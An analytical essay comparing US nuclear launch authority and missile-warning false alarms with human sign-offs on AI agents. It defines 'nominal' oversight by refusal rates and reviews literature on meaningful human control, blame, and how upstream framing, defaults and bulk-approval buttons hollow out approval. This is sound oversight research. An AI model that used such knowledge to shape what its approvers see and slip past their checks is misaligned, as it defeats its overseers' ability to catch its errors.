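# Nuclear Launch Authority as a Case of Nominal Human Oversight of Advanced AI

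## How a nuclear launch is decided and how AI agents are approved

In the United States, the president alone holds launch authority, the power to order the use of nuclear weapons. But a president responding to a missile attack would know of it only through satellites, radars, computers and the officers who read them, and would choose from options that planners had written long before. People who work with AI agents are increasingly in a similar position. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, choosing and using tools as it goes, and many agents stop before a risky step until a person approves it. The president and the user both have formal authority, the recognised right to decide, but what is their approval worth when machines have prepared everything they see? Governments have faced the nuclear form of this question for decades and have recently begun to make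 written promises about it, so the nuclear case is the better place to start.

### Who may order a launch

*All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle's study for the Federation of American Scientists, explains that the president's sole authority rests largely on policy tradition and is usually justified legally by the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief. The arrangement was much looser in the summer of 1945. The memorandum that introduced President Truman to the atomic bomb that April assumed that the United States would use it on Japan. In July, the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved the order sent to the air commander. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later described Truman's part as "a decision not to upset the existing plans". Knight-Boyle points out that Truman could have stopped the bombings, but the plans were so far advanced when they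 reached him that they would go ahead unless he objected.

Truman took firmer control of the bomb soon afterwards. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, General George Marshall wrote on a memo about the next bomb that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". On 16 September 1948, the National Security Council adopted the conclusions of a paper called NSC-30, which left the decision to use atomic weapons to "the Chief Executive when he considers such decision to be required". Truman wanted restraint, and told his defence secretary that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to use the bomb. Defenders of sole authority now usually argue instead that one person must be able to answer a surprise attack before the missiles land. For part of the Cold War, presidents also delegated some authority in advance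 to military commanders. The last formal delegation seems to have ended in 1992.

The president may ask advisers for their views before ordering a nuclear launch but does not need their agreement or that of Congress, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the command and control of nuclear forces. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command.

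Officers must refuse an illegal order, and a strike has to meet the tests of necessity, proportionality and distinction in the laws of armed conflict. But the Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that an officer who gets an unexplained order should first ask the president for more information. Lower in the chain of command, five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles. Two crews turning their keys are enough to launch, so the missiles would still launch if the other six officers refused.

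Other nuclear-armed states have different rules, and some give a council or several officials a part in the decision. Jeffrey Lewis and Bruno Tertrais compared these rules in *The Finger on the Button* (2019).

### From detection to order

Peter Feaver, a political scientist and former National Security Council official, distinguishes cases where the president wakes up the military from cases where the military wakes up the president. When the president starts the conversation, no missiles are in the air and officers have time to ask why he is calling. When the military starts it, he depends on nuclear command and control: the sensors, computers, communications, procedures and people that warn of attack, inform the decision and carry out the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on nuclear command and control cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground,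 in the air and in space.

Planning for a nuclear launch starts years before any crisis. Each president issues guidance on what nuclear weapons are to achieve, or keeps a predecessor's. The secretary of defense turns it into guidance for the armed forces, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turns that into instructions for planners. The planners choose targets and match weapons to them while lawyers review the options. The resulting strike options go into the "black book", which an aide carries near the president at all times in a briefcase known as the football. Jimmy Carter complained that the original book was too dense for a fast decision, so the planners shortened it. A former military aide to Bill Clinton likened the shorter version to a "Denny's breakfast menu".

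Knight-Boyle drew on official documents and interviews with former officials to reconstruct what would follow if missiles were on their way:

1. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations process the data and send the results to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), to Strategic Command and to the command centre in the Pentagon.
2. Warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command give their commanders a first assessment, including how confident they are that an attack is under way.
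3. Ground radars can pick up intercontinental missiles roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where the missiles came from. The teams compare the two sources because radar and infrared sensing rely on different physical principles.
4. Officials of rising rank join an emergency conference call. In a massive surprise attack the officer running it would probably bring in the president immediately, and the head of Strategic Command would explain the strike options.
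5. If the president wants to discuss a strike, the call becomes a formal decision conference. The president picks an option, asks for a different one or waits.
6. To order a strike, the president proves his identity with a code from a card called the "biscuit". The Pentagon centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which it can send within a minute. Land-based missiles could fire two minutes after their crews receive it, and submarines could do so after about fifteen. Nobody can recall a missile once it has left.

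By step 5, other people and machines have determined what has probably happened, how certain that is, how the United States could respond, and how much time is left, which analysts put at less than ten minutes. If the president decides early, he may do so before the radar data arrive, and therefore before the comparison in step 3 is complete.

The president does have some influence over the decision. He can wait until the warheads land before choosing a response. He can also ask Strategic Command for a new option, which planners could build fairly quickly if it involved few weapons, but not if it were a large strike with new objectives. The options in the black book are based on guidance that he issued or chose to keep. But he exercises most of this influence in the years before the call. During the call, he can add little to what he hears and has almost no way to check it.

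### What governments have promised

As militaries have brought AI into their systems, several governments have pledged to keep a human in the loop, meaning that an action needs a human's approval. A human "on the loop" can interrupt an automated action, which otherwise goes ahead. Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, written for weapons in general, a human operator must select and authorise specific targets. A president who picked an option from the black book would satisfy the spirit of that definition regardless of how the warning had reached him. So it matters whether a pledge covers only the decision or also the work that informs it.

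The most far-reaching national wording dates from August 2022, when the United States, the United Kingdom and France promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" is important because it covers the satellites, the software that processes their data and the resulting assessment. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) presents this text alongside later ones. The Biden administration put nearly the same formula into its Nuclear Posture Review in October 2022, and a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea repeated it in a document that all three countries and Pakistan endorsed.

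In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a diplomatic achievement, but the statement covers only the decision itself. If software assembled all the warning information without human review and a president then ordered a launch, both governments would still have met the commitment.

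Congress took a different approach in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which states a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It lists the functioning of weapons systems, the "validation of communication from command authorities" and the principle of "positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision. These all concern what happens as an order passes down to the forces, and the section does not mention the information that passes up the chain of command.

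The national reports for the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty described human control in different terms. The Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions about starting or ending nuclear use. This still covers the information stage but drops the 2022 phrase "all actions critical to". Read strictly, the 2022 text requires human involvement at every critical step, while the new wording could be met by involving a human at only one point. The drafters may have meant nothing by the change. France referred back to the 2022 commitment. Russia wrote that human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", which could include warning but is too vague to commit anyone to human involvement there. The conference ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press,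 *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026), and these remain the statements of individual governments.

| Text | Informing the decision | The decision itself | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, UK and France, August 2022 | Yes | Implied | Yes |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | No | Yes | No |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | No | Implied | Yes |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | No | "Ultimate responsibility" only | Human control of weapons systems |
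| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Yes, as part of the whole system | Yes | Yes |
| US national report, May 2026 | Yes | Implied | Yes |
| Russian national report, 2026 | Unclear | Yes, in general terms | Unclear |
| Indian statements, February and October 2026 | No | Yes | No |

The United Nations text in the table is the General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In it the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. In American usage, those systems include the warning sensors. The preamble is closer to the present question than any of the national pledges, since it records a concern that AI could bring "induced distortions in decision-making environments" and shorten the time to respond. The Assembly's request about doctrine was more modest.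 It asked nuclear states to affirm in their doctrines that their AI-equipped systems will stay under human control and oversight and "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

The preamble also credits the "informing and executing" formula to France and Britain alone, and mentions the United States only for the narrower sentence agreed with China. The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). None of the nuclear-armed states voted for it, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies. The United States had already voted against it in committee, as the Arms Control Association reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A government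 can evidently make the broader promise itself without supporting an Assembly resolution that demands it.

Talks continued through 2026 without closing the gap. In June, UN members held their first meeting under UN auspices on military AI and international security, an informal exchange in Geneva described in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). The Assembly had put the nuclear question on the agenda for its session that opened in the autumn. At that session, on 19 October, the Indian delegate Manish Tewari said that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" (*India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, News India Times, 2026). His statement, too, addresses only the decision, not the stages before it. The next day Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, said that AI is entering early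 warning and information gathering, and that it is "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control" (*New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI*, ETV Bharat, 2026).

Even the broadest pledge is fairly easy to keep. Officers already pass information from the sensors to the president, and an officer who relays a computer's confidence figure is "involved" in informing the decision even if he could not tell that the figure was wrong. The Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions or limits for AI tools in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice. Russia has objected to terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define them clearly. This is accurate, though Russia's motive for objecting may be doubted.

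### What a sign-off on an AI agent looks like

According to the Congressional Research Service, General Anthony Cotton, a former head of Strategic Command, has said that the command will use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. Software used in this way is a decision-support system, which gives a person assessments or recommendations to accept or reject. Unlike an AI agent, it does not take the action itself.

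Most current agents combine a language model, which is a program that produces text, with ordinary software. The model writes a request to use a tool, for instance to read a file or search the web. The software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which writes the next request. This repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops it. A sign-off is a human approval required before a proposed action can go ahead. In an agent, it comes after the model writes a request and before the software carries it out. Developers or users decide which requests need a sign-off. An agent can usually read a file without one, but may need one to delete files or send a message.

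Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why an application no longer builds. The agent opens forty files, runs the build, and concludes from the error message that leftover temporary files are getting in the way. It then asks to run a command that would delete a folder called "cache". The software pauses and shows the programmer the command, a one-sentence explanation from the model, and buttons to approve or refuse. Often another button approves all later commands of the same type. The programmer reads the explanation, finds it reasonable and clicks approve, and the folder is deleted.

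The window didn't show enough to tell whether that was the right answer. If a colleague had put the only copy of some customer records in that folder, the command was a serious mistake, yet the window would have looked the same. The programmer could have checked by opening the folder, which takes half a minute, but nothing in the window gave a reason to. A president has no comparable way to check a report of an incoming missile.

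The two approvals also differ in who prepares them. Planners and lawyers prepare the strike options years ahead, separately from the satellites that report an attack, and radars provide a second check on that report if there is time to wait for it. With the coding agent, a single model selects the evidence, makes the diagnosis, proposes the action and writes the justification. A mistake in the diagnosis therefore carries over into the justification, and the programmer has no second check unless they seek one out.

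## What makes human oversight nominal

The programmer who approved the deletion would have clicked the same button whether or not the folder held the only copy of the customer records. More generally, a sign-off is nominal for a given kind of error to the degree that the approver would give the same answer whether or not the error was present.

The definition refers to a kind of error because one person can be good at catching some kinds of mistakes and unable to catch others. A programmer who misses the records in the cache folder would probably notice a command to delete the entire project. The definition also allows for degrees, since most approvers catch only some errors of a given kind.

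### Measuring it

Take a batch of proposals that an approver has already answered, and sort them by whether they were right or wrong. The detection rate is the share of wrong proposals that the approver refused, written P(refuse | wrong). The approver will have refused some good proposals too, and their share is P(refuse | right). The measure is the difference between the two:

P(refuse | wrong) − P(refuse | right)

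If an approver refuses 60% of wrong proposals and 5% of right ones, the difference between the two rates is 0.55. An approver who refuses 5% of both scores 0, and their answers depend on something other than whether the proposal is wrong. A perfect approver scores 1. An approver who refuses right proposals more often than wrong ones scores below zero, and their oversight is worse than none rather than nominal. Medical statisticians call this quantity Youden's index and use it to rate diagnostic tests.

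The score depends on the approver's situation as well as their skill. Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from the amount of evidence they want before they act. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies this distinction to people who take advice from AI, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats overseeing an AI system as a search for cues that something has gone wrong. If the approver who scored 0.55 were pressured to stop holding up good work, they might start refusing only one right proposal in a thousand. Under the theory's usual assumptions, they would then catch only about 12% of the wrong proposals, and their score would drop to about 0.12. They could still tell right proposals from wrong ones as well as before, but they would need much stronger evidence before refusing one. An organisation can therefore make a competent approver nearly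 nominal just by discouraging refusals.

The score also has a maximum, which depends on the information the approver receives. Suppose one in five wrong proposals has a warning sign that right proposals never have, and the other four look exactly like right ones. The best possible score is then 0.20, which the approver gets by refusing every proposal with the sign and accepting the rest. Refusing any of the others would lower the score, because the approver would be guessing. Training can help people reach the maximum, but only new evidence can raise it, as when the programmer opens the folder.

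A president may face a launch decision once or, more likely, never, so there is no set of past decisions to analyze. The two probabilities therefore describe what the president would do across the situations that could lead to the same call. Exercises can help estimate this, as can asking which parts of the briefing would differ if the warning were false. If no part would differ, the score for that kind of false warning is zero, regardless of who is president.

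### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) offers an economic theory of approval without knowledge. It distinguishes the right to decide from effective control over decisions, and notes in passing that a country's president "really controls only a small number of the decisions made by the executive branch". The paper attributes this gap to differences in information. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but has little reason to do so if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things.

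Their model has a principal, who holds formal authority, and an agent, which in economics means anyone who acts on another's behalf. To avoid confusion with AI agents, call this person the subordinate. The two must choose one project from several that look identical until somebody investigates. The principal's favourite project would be worth B to her. The subordinate's favourite may be a different one, and on average it would be worth αB to her, where α is a number above 0 and no higher than 1 that measures how far their interests agree. Some projects are so bad that neither person would pick one blindly. The decision then goes as follows:

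1. Both investigate. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. Anyone who fails learns nothing.
2. If the subordinate is informed, he proposes the project he likes best.
3. If the principal is informed, she chooses her own favourite, whatever he proposed. If she is uninformed, she accepts his proposal.
4. If neither of them is informed, they do nothing.

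The principal's knowledge therefore determines the outcome with probability E, and the subordinate's with probability (1−E)e. If E is 0.1 and e is 0.9, the principal's knowledge determines the outcome in 10% of cases and the subordinate's in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. In the remaining 9%, neither knows enough to act. The principal has the formal right to decide in every case, but the subordinate has real authority about eight times as often as she does.

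A proposal counts as wrong if it isn't the principal's favourite project. An informed principal refuses every wrong proposal and no right ones, while an uninformed principal refuses nothing. The measure of nominal oversight, the difference between the refusal rates for wrong and right proposals, therefore equals E, the probability that the principal is informed, which here is only 0.1.

It may still be sensible for her to accept. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, her expected benefit is EB + (1−E)eαB, or about 0.75B if α is 0.8. If she refused everything she could not judge for herself, she would get only 0.1B. In the basic model, an uninformed principal is always right to accept, because the subordinate's favourite option is never worse for her than doing nothing.

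Real proposals can be worse than doing nothing, so an approver who can't check them should accept if the likely gain from right proposals outweighs the likely loss from wrong ones. Suppose one proposed deletion in a hundred is a mistake and each good one saves the programmer five minutes. Approving them all without looking is worthwhile as long as a mistake loses the programmer less than 99 times five minutes, or about eight hours of work. If opening the folder takes half a minute and would reveal the mistake, looking first is better once a mistake would lose more than fifty minutes of work.

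In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider projects that would hurt the principal. If the subordinate might favour such a project, the principal can withhold her approval until he shows her evidence that his proposal isn't one. The evidence has to be hard information, which the other party can verify without effort. Soft information is only a suggestion that the principal has to accept or reject. The explanation in the programmer's window is soft information, while a listing of the folder's contents would be hard information.

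In the model, oversight also tends to become nominal as a subordinate improves. Becoming informed is worth (1−αe)B to the principal. With e at 0.9, this is 0.55B if α is 0.5, but only 0.19B if α is 0.9. A principal with a capable and well-meaning subordinate will sensibly spend less effort on checking, and will then miss more of the subordinate's remaining mistakes. Supervising many subordinates has a similar effect because attending to one makes it harder to attend to the others.

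Urgency can remove the check altogether. In a variant of the model, the principal can investigate only after the proposal arrives, and she loses profit for as long as she delays. Suppose α is 0.8 and she starts with a 10% chance per week of finding out what the project is worth. If we ignore interest, she should approve the project without any investigation if the product will sell for less than 40 weeks.

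The model assumes that a principal is either fully informed or knows that she is ignorant. Many real approvers are in between, and some believe they are informed because they have read a fluent explanation or heard a high confidence figure. The model also assumes that the principal's knowledge comes from her own investigation. During a launch call, nearly everything the president knows about the attack comes from the warning system, so a detailed briefing does little to raise his E because it would include any mistakes the system had made.

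### Four difficult approvers

Some approvers look nominal and aren't, or look independent while adding nothing. The table gives invented figures for several of them.

| Approver | Refuses if wrong | Refuses if right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees 97% of the time and catches every error | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Agrees 97% of the time regardless of errors | 3% | 3% | 0 |
| Refuses at random | 30% | 30% | 0 |
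| Judges only values, faced with an error of fact | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Judges only values, faced with an option that conflicts with them | 90% | 5% | 0.85 |
| Approves everything after an hour's delay | 0% | 0% | 0 |

If a system is right 97% of the time, an approver who refuses only the wrong 3% of its proposals is doing a perfect job. Someone who refuses the same number without regard to their merits has the same agreement rate but contributes nothing. The rate alone is therefore not enough to judge an approver, though regulators have sometimes treated it as if it were. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes official European and British guidance warning that if people agree with an algorithm too often, its decisions should count as fully automated. But if the system is right 97% of the time, an approver who tried to look independent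 by refusing 10 of every 100 proposals would have to refuse at least seven good ones. High agreement is a reason to examine an approver more closely, and real approval rates for AI agents need the same caution.

The measure subtracts one rate from the other because the detection rate alone can make random refusal look effective. An approver who randomly refuses 30% of all requests prevents 30% of the errors, but also 30% of the useful work. Running the system less often would have the same effect without an approver.

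An approver who can't judge the facts but does decide what matters is harder to classify. Someone who asks an AI agent to book a trip may be unable to tell whether it found the cheapest fare, but can refuse to fly at three in the morning. Their approval is a real check on flight times but only a nominal one on fares. Similarly, a president can't test the report of an attack, but he can reject an option that would kill more people than he is willing to kill, or refuse to launch on warning at all.

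Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they point out that people can lose control at one level while keeping it at another. The approver who decides the values sets the goals, but achieving them also depends on sensing what is happening, which the machine does in these cases. A president who has thought carefully about how to answer an attack may choose exactly the response he believes in when no attack is happening. His choice of values is genuine, but it doesn't protect against that error.

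Finally, an approver may only add delay. Suppose a manager approves every change an hour after receiving it, and during that hour an automatic test stops 40% of the bad changes and 2% of the good ones. The whole arrangement scores 0.38, but the manager's answer contributes nothing to that score, and a timer would work equally well. The delay is worth keeping if the test needs the hour. Ground radars also need several minutes to confirm or contradict a satellite warning, so a pause before the president decides could be valuable even if his judgment added nothing.

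An approver may also never refuse because others have learned not to propose anything bad. This approver would refuse a bad proposal, so their sign-off isn't nominal, even though their record of approvals looks the same as the manager's. Aghion and Tirole warn that anyone who measures authority by counting refusals has to correct for this self-censorship.

### Monitoring, control and blame

Nominal oversight overlaps with several related ideas, the simplest of which is monitoring, in which a person watches a system but may have no power over it. A nominal approver can withhold approval but can't recognise the system's errors, while an observer may recognise every error and be unable to stop any of them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* separates monitoring, which depends on knowledge, from intervention, which requires the means to stop or change what the system does.

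Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, combine both in a list of four conditions for effective oversight:

- causal power, meaning that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects
- epistemic access, meaning that they know enough about the situation and about what would reduce the risk
- self-control, meaning that they can choose a course of action and follow it through
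- fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk.

A mere observer fails the condition of causal power, as does someone with only what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. A president has more causal power than almost anybody, but he lacks epistemic access when a warning is false. The four conditions are useful for finding out why a sign-off is nominal, but a person could appear to meet them all and still miss most errors of some particular kind, so the measure is needed as well.

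In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) draw the boundaries of oversight differently. They use "control" for measures taken before or during a system's operation and "oversight" for governance and review afterwards, so a sign-off before an action would count as control. Their central point is still close to the definition used here. They call the ability to detect failures the fundamental requirement of oversight and describe automated systems in which humans are present "to check a box" while the design leaves no room for their judgment.

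"Meaningful human control" is a broader idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments adopted the phrase to express the principle that humans should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force, and morally responsible for them, but they left its meaning vague. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tries to define it. The paper argues that being in the loop is not enough, since a person may be present and able to act but have too little information to act well. It sets two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires that the system be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires that every outcome be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

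*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines tracing more strictly, requiring that the person to whom an outcome is traced understood the system and could influence it. Neither condition held in its example of a ration shop in India that depended on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. The shop's system denied people food despite a constitutional commitment to provide it, and no identifiable person bore effective responsibility for the denial.

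These conditions apply to a whole system, whereas nominal oversight is a property of one sign-off. A lift that stops when something blocks its doors responds to the right facts and reasons, and its makers are accountable for it, although nobody approves each journey. If the building's owner added an attendant who pressed "approve" without looking, the attendant's sign-off would be nominal and the lift would be under as much control as before. Conversely, a clerk may reliably catch misspelt names on a list of benefit claimants while the rules that produce the list don't reflect what the legislature intended. The clerk's sign-off is real for misspelt names, but the system fails the tracking condition.

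A launch after a false warning would be a difficult case for the theory. Tracking would fail because the system responded to an attack that did not exist. Tracing in its original form would easily succeed because everyone would know which president gave the order. It is doubtful that the stricter form would succeed, because the president could influence the outcome but did not understand where the warning came from. The original form can therefore be satisfied even when the person who made the decision was not able to make it well.

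*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes what happens to such a person after an accident. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with limited control takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish's main example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Early on 28 March, two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but then a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. Someone had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and these blocked pipes that should have supplied more water.

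The control room had no indicator for the closed valves and no direct reading of the water level in the steam generators. The operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Less attention went to the managers, who had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the clogged pipe and had encouraged shortcuts in testing the valves.

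Elish's idea is about who gets blamed, which may not match the quality of oversight. The operators at Three Mile Island were not nominal overseers, since their decision about the pumps made the accident much worse. They had real power but bad information, and took more than their share of the blame. Someone who clicks through a thousand harmless requests from an AI agent, on the other hand, may be an entirely nominal overseer and never be blamed for anything. But a sign-off does make it easier to misplace blame later, because it records that a named person approved the action, and usually not whether that person could have known better.

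### Whether requiring a human makes matters worse

Green mainly argues that laws requiring human oversight can do harm even when everyone means well. When critics consider an algorithm inaccurate or unfair, officials who want to use it promise that a person will review its decisions. The evidence suggests that people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong. They override good advice and follow poor advice, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine despite evidence against it. The errors therefore mostly remain, but the promise of review lets an agency adopt a system that it could not otherwise have defended to critics.

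Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty of them restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means. He points out that, read literally, such rules can be avoided with "any nominal form of human involvement". Fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input without giving a standard for what qualifies.

One of Green's examples is a Wisconsin Supreme Court case about COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court allowed judges to consult the score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion, and it upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score cannot improve sentencing, and so has no purpose, unless it changes some sentences. The court relied on judges' discretion to deal with errors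 in the score, although there was little evidence that judges could do this.

Green also describes a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false match by a facial recognition system. The companies behind the system blamed the police who had used it. The city's police chief, who had himself admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed a sloppy investigation. This is another example of Elish's crumple zone, and Green adds that a policy of human oversight can create one in advance. Leaders and suppliers take credit for the technology when it works and blame the human reviewer when it fails.

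The best reply accepts much of this evidence but questions what follows from it. Sterz and colleagues read the research on human oversight as mixed, and cite studies in which operators found errors made by automated systems. They also describe a method in which software decides a case alone if only one answer is plausible, and otherwise gives a person a short list to choose from. For some tasks, people were more accurate choosing from the list than choosing freely. Green himself mentions that staff at a child-welfare agency in Pennsylvania overrode many of their algorithm's mistakes. If oversight works only under some conditions, a law could require those conditions, along with evidence that reviewers catch the errors they are there to catch. A system that passed such a test would deserve some of the confidence that people now place in it just because a human reviews its decisions.

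Green would accept much of this. He doesn't want to remove human review, and he would require agencies to show that their form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. He remains sceptical for three reasons. Agencies often adopt a system because it outperforms people, then ask those people to find its mistakes. The policies also lack a clear measure of success, because they require both the consistency of fixed rules and the flexibility of human discretion without addressing the conflict between them. Finally, even perfect review would not fix a system with an unjust purpose, and could make it harder to oppose. The reply does not resolve that last point, because catching errors does not help when the system is doing what its owners want.

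Whether people can catch errors depends largely on what they can check. Many of Green's examples involve predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which a judge cannot verify at the time of the decision. A programmer, by contrast, can open a folder to see what is in it. People may not check even when they can, as the Detroit arrest shows, but better design and training could help. Where the approver has no way to check, Green's argument applies almost in full. A false report of incoming missiles, with under ten minutes to decide, comes close to this situation, and none of the governments' pledges to keep a human in the loop requires evidence that the human would notice the error.

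## How warning systems shape the question before a human answers it

An approver can judge only what reaches them, and other people and machines decide most of that in advance. This earlier work, called upstream framing, sets the detection threshold, the classification of whatever crosses it, the stated confidence, what the report leaves out, the options offered, the default and the deadline. All seven are present in a launch call, and they were also present in the window where a programmer was asked whether to delete the cache folder.

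### The elements of upstream framing

The detection threshold determines which events raise a question. American warning satellites compare the heat they detect with the patterns of known missiles, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look much the same. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the system has to be sensitive enough to catch every launch without overwhelming its operators with irrelevant detections. In 1979, officers held 78 conferences about possible threats to North America and another 1,544 about more routine events. For an AI agent, the threshold is the rule that determines which requests need a sign-off. If the rule covers commands that delete files but not commands that overwrite them, the programmer will never see a request to replace the customer records with an empty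 file.

A system can detect something real and still classify it wrongly. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the West Coast picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit and reported a missile launched from a submarine. On 15 March 1980, Soviet submarines launched four missiles as part of troop training. One of them might have been heading for an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*. The missile was real, and only the suggestion that it might be an attack was wrong. The coding agent made a similar judgment when it saw a folder called "cache" and classified the contents as leftovers.

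William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the telephone at four in the morning for the October alarm. He listened to NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained. His memo that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), added that another radar had reported a track with high confidence a few weeks earlier. The track was accurate, but the object was space debris. High confidence that a radar is working, or that an object is there, is easy to mistake for high confidence that an attack has begun. An AI agent's explanation can mislead in the same way. The agent may be right to be confident that deleting a folder will fix the build, even if somebody needs the files in it.

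Omissions are harder to notice than mistakes. After a false alarm in November 1979, the State Department's *TNF* (1979), a telegram to the American mission at NATO, supplied talking points for reassuring allies. According to the talking points, staff had recognised the data as false "almost immediately" and a few fighter aircraft had taken off. They omitted that the president's emergency airborne command post had also taken off, and that NORAD's own staff could not tell at first that the attack was false. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, had included both points in his account for Carter. Every statement in the talking points was defensible, but an ally who relied on them would have got a calmer picture than the president did. The programmer's window similarly did not show the contents of the folder.

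The options a person is given shape the decision as much as the facts do. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* (June 1980), Odom compared the American plan for nuclear war with the German and Russian war plans of 1914, which assumed a short war, could not be reversed once begun, and had no connection to anyone's war aims. He wanted the president to have "less cataclysmic options". The coding agent's window likewise had no button for moving the folder somewhere safe, which would have fixed the build just as well and done no harm if the diagnosis was wrong.

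The default is what happens if nobody answers. If the president gives no order, there is no launch. But smaller steps had a different default. Until June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had instructions to alert the bomber crews at any indication of an attack. An AI agent has a safe default if it waits indefinitely for an answer. If it goes ahead after thirty seconds of silence, the user has only a chance to object. If the user clicks a button that approves all later commands of one type, the agent can run those commands for the rest of the task without asking again.

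Finally, the deadline depends on policy as well as physics. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine can take much less. But the president has to decide before it lands only if he would be unable to respond afterward. Odom therefore wanted command posts and communications that could survive a large attack, so that the president could respond "at a time of our choosing" instead of in the five or ten minutes that NORAD could give him. A coding agent's deadline is usually much less strict, since looking in the folder only leaves the agent idle for half a minute.

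### What a second channel is worth

The first four elements determine how strong the evidence for an attack appears, and a simple calculation can show how strong it really is. Suppose the chance of an attack on any occasion is 1 in 100,000, and a sensor detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 occasions without one. These invented figures describe a very good sensor.

In 10 million such occasions, there will be 100 attacks, of which the sensor will detect 99, and about 10,000 false alarms. An alarm therefore comes from a real attack in 99 cases out of 10,099, or about 1%. The sensor is rarely wrong, but nearly all its alarms are false because attacks are much rarer than its errors.

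A second sensor with the same accuracy can serve as an independent channel, meaning a source of evidence that does not share the errors of the system it checks. It will then repeat only about ten of the 10,000 false alarms and confirm 98 of the 99 real ones, so when both sensors raise an alarm, the chance of attack is 91%. But if both sensors send their data through the same faulty computer, the second will repeat every false alarm the computer causes, and the chance stays at about 1%.

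| Evidence | Real attacks | False alarms | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Two alarms, independent sensors | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| Two alarms, all faults shared | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
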